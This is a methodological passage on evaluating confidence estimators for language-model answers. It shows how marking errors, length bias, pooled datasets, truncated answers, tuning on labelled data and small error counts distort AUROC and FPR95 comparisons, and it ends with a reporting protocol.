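With both error rates at 15%, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.71 and one of 0.65 appears as 0.605. Every estimator's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so their order stays the same in a large enough test. In a smaller test, sampling error can reverse the order more easily because the gaps are narrower. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the similarity scores, the ranking of the estimators changed.

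### Marking errors that depend on length

Errors that depend on something the estimator also measures are more serious. Scoring answers by word overlap can produce such errors. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches. A standard overlap measure, the harmonic mean of precision (1/6) and recall (1), gives this correct answer a score of 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.5, it counts as wrong, while the one-word answer "Paris" counts as right.

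Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 60% of each group are correct. The marking rule makes no mistakes on short answers but rejects half of the correct long ones.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 30 | 30 |
| Actually wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Marked right | 30 | 15 |
| Marked wrong | 20 | 35 |

A score that ranks short answers higher has a true AUROC of 0.50, because length is unrelated to correctness in this example. With the faulty marks, 67% of the answers marked right are short, compared with 36% of those marked wrong, so the score's AUROC rises to 0.65. The AUROC for whole-answer probability would be inflated in the same way, since each extra token lowers the probability.

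*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias shared by a confidence score and the correctness marks consistently shifts AUROC in one direction, rather than only adding noise. It describes length bias as the most severe case and one that already affects benchmarks. Less obvious biases may also matter. If a model judge's marks depend on vocabulary or writing style, and a model's stated confidence varies with the same features, the two could agree for reasons unrelated to correctness.

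Model judges appear to be less biased by length than the other usual marking methods, but Liu and colleagues cite evidence that some still favour longer answers or answers from models like themselves. A judge that favours long answers would penalise confidence scores that are higher for short answers, which is the opposite of word overlap's effect.

Most of the mathematics results for token probabilities come from checking whether the final number exactly matches the correct answer, so the length of the chain of thought doesn't directly affect the marking. But exact matching can count a formatting error as a mathematical one. The GSM8K prompt used by Miao and colleagues requires the model to write only an integer after "Answer:". If the model adds a unit and the marking program doesn't remove it, a correct solution is marked wrong, and a confidence score that responds to unusual formatting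 appears to have detected an error.

### Using multiple-choice options as answers

Liu and colleagues propose a test that avoids uncertain marks altogether:

1. Take a multiple-choice question and rewrite it as an open question without the options.
2. Insert each option in turn as though the model had generated it.
3. Compute a confidence score for each option. Methods that compare samples first generate several answers to the open question and then measure how well the option fits with them.
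4. Compute AUROC over all the options, whose marks come with the dataset.

The new test ranked the six scores based on the model's internals in the same order as the 0.9 cut-off did. It also ranked six scores based on sampled answers in the same order as that cut-off, except that third and fourth place were swapped. This gives the new test modest support, because the other two cut-offs produced different rankings and nobody knows which cut-off is best.

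The new test also measures something different, because every question contributes one right option and the same number of wrong ones. A score that reflects only the difficulty of the question therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, though it could do well in an ordinary test. So a low result on the new test doesn't contradict a high one on generated answers.

Liu and colleagues present the test as a complement to existing tests, because the options may not resemble anything the model would generate. The options are also short phrases with no chain of thought, so the test can't show whether an estimator detects a mistake in a long derivation.

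Results on TruthfulQA suggest that the source of the answers can strongly affect how methods rank. In Wang and colleagues' test, ITI's linear probes, trained on the dataset's ready-made answers, beat both CoE-C and the trained classifier MIND. When Miao and colleagues scored the model's own generated answers, ITI came last, behind CoE-C (AUROC 0.609) and MIND (0.520). The two tests may also differ in other ways.

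### Mixing datasets

Pooling questions from different sources can change the ranking even when every answer is marked correctly. To test their method on varied questions, Miao and colleagues mixed equal numbers of answers from GSM8K and TheoremQA and computed one AUROC for the whole set. The table compares Llama3-8B's results on this mixed set with its results on mathematics, which average separate AUROCs for GSM8K and MATH.

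| Score | Mathematics, averaged | GSM8K and TheoremQA, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.442 | 0.793 |
| Maximum probability | 0.585 | 0.474 |
| Entropy | 0.602 | 0.484 |
| CoE-R | 0.732 | 0.785 |
| Circe | 0.792 | 0.832 |

On mathematics, P(True) does worse than chance and scores 29 percentage points below CoE-R. On the mixture, it scores slightly above CoE-R. Maximum probability falls from above chance on mathematics to slightly below chance on the mixture.

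A score could produce the jump seen with P(True) just by separating the two datasets. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 GSM8K answers right but 20 of 100 TheoremQA answers, P(True) is always higher on GSM8K, and the AUROC of P(True) within each dataset is 0.44.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | TheoremQA | 6,400 | 100% |
| Either dataset | The same dataset | 3,200 | 44% |
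| TheoremQA | GSM8K | 400 | 0% |

The pooled AUROC is 0.78, close to the reported 0.793, although the score is worse than chance within both datasets.

This explanation is an inference, because Miao and colleagues don't report how P(True) scored each dataset. The mixture also replaces MATH with TheoremQA, so P(True) might simply work better on the new questions, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. P(True)'s AUROC averaged 0.442 over GSM8K and MATH, and 0.500 over TheoremQA and CommonsenseQA. For it to reach 0.79 on both GSM8K and TheoremQA, it would have to be about 0.09 on MATH and 0.21 on CommonsenseQA.

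A difference in software or prompts is harder to rule out. The P(True) averages for mathematics and reasoning match those of Wang and colleagues, as do the other repeated baseline figures, but the result for the mixture must come from a newer run. If the newer version of P(True) works better, the older averages are weak evidence of how it performs within each dataset.

A simple baseline would show how much a mixture rewards recognising the source. It gives every answer the accuracy of its dataset as a confidence score. For two datasets of equal size with accuracies a₁ and a₂, and an overall accuracy of a, its AUROC is

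½ + |a₁ − a₂| / (8a(1 − a))

This baseline is 0.80 when the accuracies are 80% and 20%, and 0.60 when they are 70% and 50%. An estimator that doesn't beat it may have learned nothing about individual answers. Such an estimator could still help a system that receives the same mixture of questions, but not one that receives only grade-school mathematics.

### Answers cut off at the token limit

In the 2024 comparison, about 326 of Llama3-8B's 5,000 MATH answers (6.5%) hit the 2,048-token limit. The share was 5.1% for Mistral-7B, 3.3% for Qwen2-7B and 0.3% for Qwen1.5-7B. An answer cut off at the limit usually counts as wrong because it has no final result to match.

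An estimator can then gain credit for detecting that an answer is unfinished. If t is the share of wrong answers that hit the limit, and A is the estimator's AUROC on finished answers, the overall AUROC lies between

(1 − t) × A and (1 − t) × A + t

The overall AUROC is highest if every right answer scores higher than every unfinished one, and lowest if every right answer scores lower. If 70% of the MATH answers are wrong, unfinished answers make up 9.3% of the wrong ones. Two estimators that both have an AUROC of 0.60 on finished answers could then have overall AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.54.

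Estimators could plausibly fall at opposite ends of this range. A score that ranks shorter answers higher puts the unfinished answers last because they are the longest. Averaged token probabilities may put them first if the model is stuck repeating the same text, since repetition is easy to predict. A user doesn't need either score to find these answers, because the software already records whether the model stopped by itself.

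Truncation can't explain all of Chain-of-Embedding's advantage. For Llama3-8B on mathematics, CoE-C led entropy by 12.9 percentage points. If at least half of the MATH answers were wrong, truncation could account for at most 13 points on MATH, and therefore at most 6.5 points of the mathematics average, because MATH makes up half of that average. For Qwen1.5-7B, where almost every answer finished, CoE-C still led entropy by 4.9 points.

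### Choosing weights on marked answers

Miao and colleagues call Circe training-free because they don't train a classifier or change the model. But choosing the weights of its three parts requires marked answers. For each subject, they tried 5,151 combinations of weights on a fifth of the questions. Each combination gave 15 results, one for every pairing of five models with three measures. They kept the combination that beat the strongest baseline in the most results.

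For mathematics, this takes about 1,260 questions, or 6,300 marked answers across the five models. The risk of overfitting is small because there are only two free weights and the test questions are separate. The larger problem is that the baselines use none of these marked answers, which could have been used to choose the temperature for temperature scaling, combine entropy with CoE-R, or decide which part of an answer to score.

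A fairer test would compare Circe with a weighted combination of geometry and likelihood, two signals that existed before it. In the ablation, Circe beat that combination by only 2.1 percentage points, and even this lead could be too high if Miao and colleagues didn't choose new weights for the two signals.

Because the weights differ so much between subjects, a system that receives several kinds of question has to identify the subject of each one before it can score the answer.

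### Too few wrong answers

If the Belebele test used all 900 questions, Qwen2.5-14B got only 42 wrong. Its FPR95 would then change only in steps of 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points.

| Score | Wrong answers accepted | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32 of 42 | 76.2% | 0.690 |
| Length-normalised entropy over several samples | 34 of 42 | 81.0% | 0.713 |
| Maximum probability | 35 of 42 | 83.3% | 0.650 |
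| Entropy | 36 of 42 | 85.7% | 0.664 |

Maximum probability beats entropy on FPR95 because of a single answer.

The counts also conflict with the 80% test split that Miao and colleagues describe, which would contain 720 questions. At the model's accuracy of 95.3%, about 34 of those answers would be wrong, and an FPR95 of 83.3% would be impossible because it isn't a multiple of 1/34. All 12 baseline values are multiples of 1/42, and 42 errors would mean an accuracy of 95.3% on 900 questions but 94.2% on 720. The baseline results for this model therefore appear to cover all 900 questions, including the 180 meant for choosing weights. If Circe's own result covers only 720, the methods were not compared on the same answers, and if it covers all 900, the test includes questions used for tuning.

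Away from chance, the standard error of AUROC for m right and n wrong answers is approximately

SE = √(v × (1/m + 1/n))

Under the equal-variance normal model, v is 0.074 at an AUROC of 0.65. With 858 right and 42 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.043, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.57 to 0.73. All four AUROCs in the table fall within that interval.

Most of this error comes from the small number of wrong answers. Even with unlimited right answers, 42 wrong ones would leave a standard error of 0.042. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 780 wrong answers, and therefore nearly 17,000 questions.

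FPR95 has two sources of error. The wrong answers are a sample, and so are the right answers that set the threshold. If f is the false-positive rate and s is the number of percentage points by which it rises for each extra point of recall near the threshold, then

SE = √(f(1 − f)/n + s² × 0.95 × 0.05/m)

For an AUROC of 0.65, the normal model gives f = 0.86 and s = 2.1. The standard error is then about 5.5 percentage points, more than the difference between maximum probability and the sampled entropy score in the table.

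Comparing two scores on the same answers is more precise than these errors suggest, because an unusually hard set of answers tends to lower both AUROCs. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.043 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.019, which is still larger than the gap of 0.014 between entropy and maximum probability. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty directly with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions with replacement and recomputes the difference. When a test has several answers per question, the bootstrap should draw each question with all its answers, since answers to the same question are not independent.

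### A reporting protocol

A study that compares confidence estimators should:

1. State the marking rule and any cut-off, have people check a sample of the marks, and compare the error rates for short and long answers. For free-form answers, it should repeat the ranking with a second marking rule.
2. Report AUROC and FPR95 for each dataset separately. Any pooled result should appear next to the AUROC of a score that knows only which dataset each question came from.
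3. Give the token limit and the share of answers that reached it, and repeat the comparison on finished answers only.
4. State how many marked answers each method used, including those used to choose weights, temperatures or the direction of a score, and offer the same answers to the baselines.
5. Run every method on the same test answers instead of copying baseline results from an earlier paper.
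6. Give the numbers of right and wrong answers for each model and dataset, with a confidence interval for the difference between methods.
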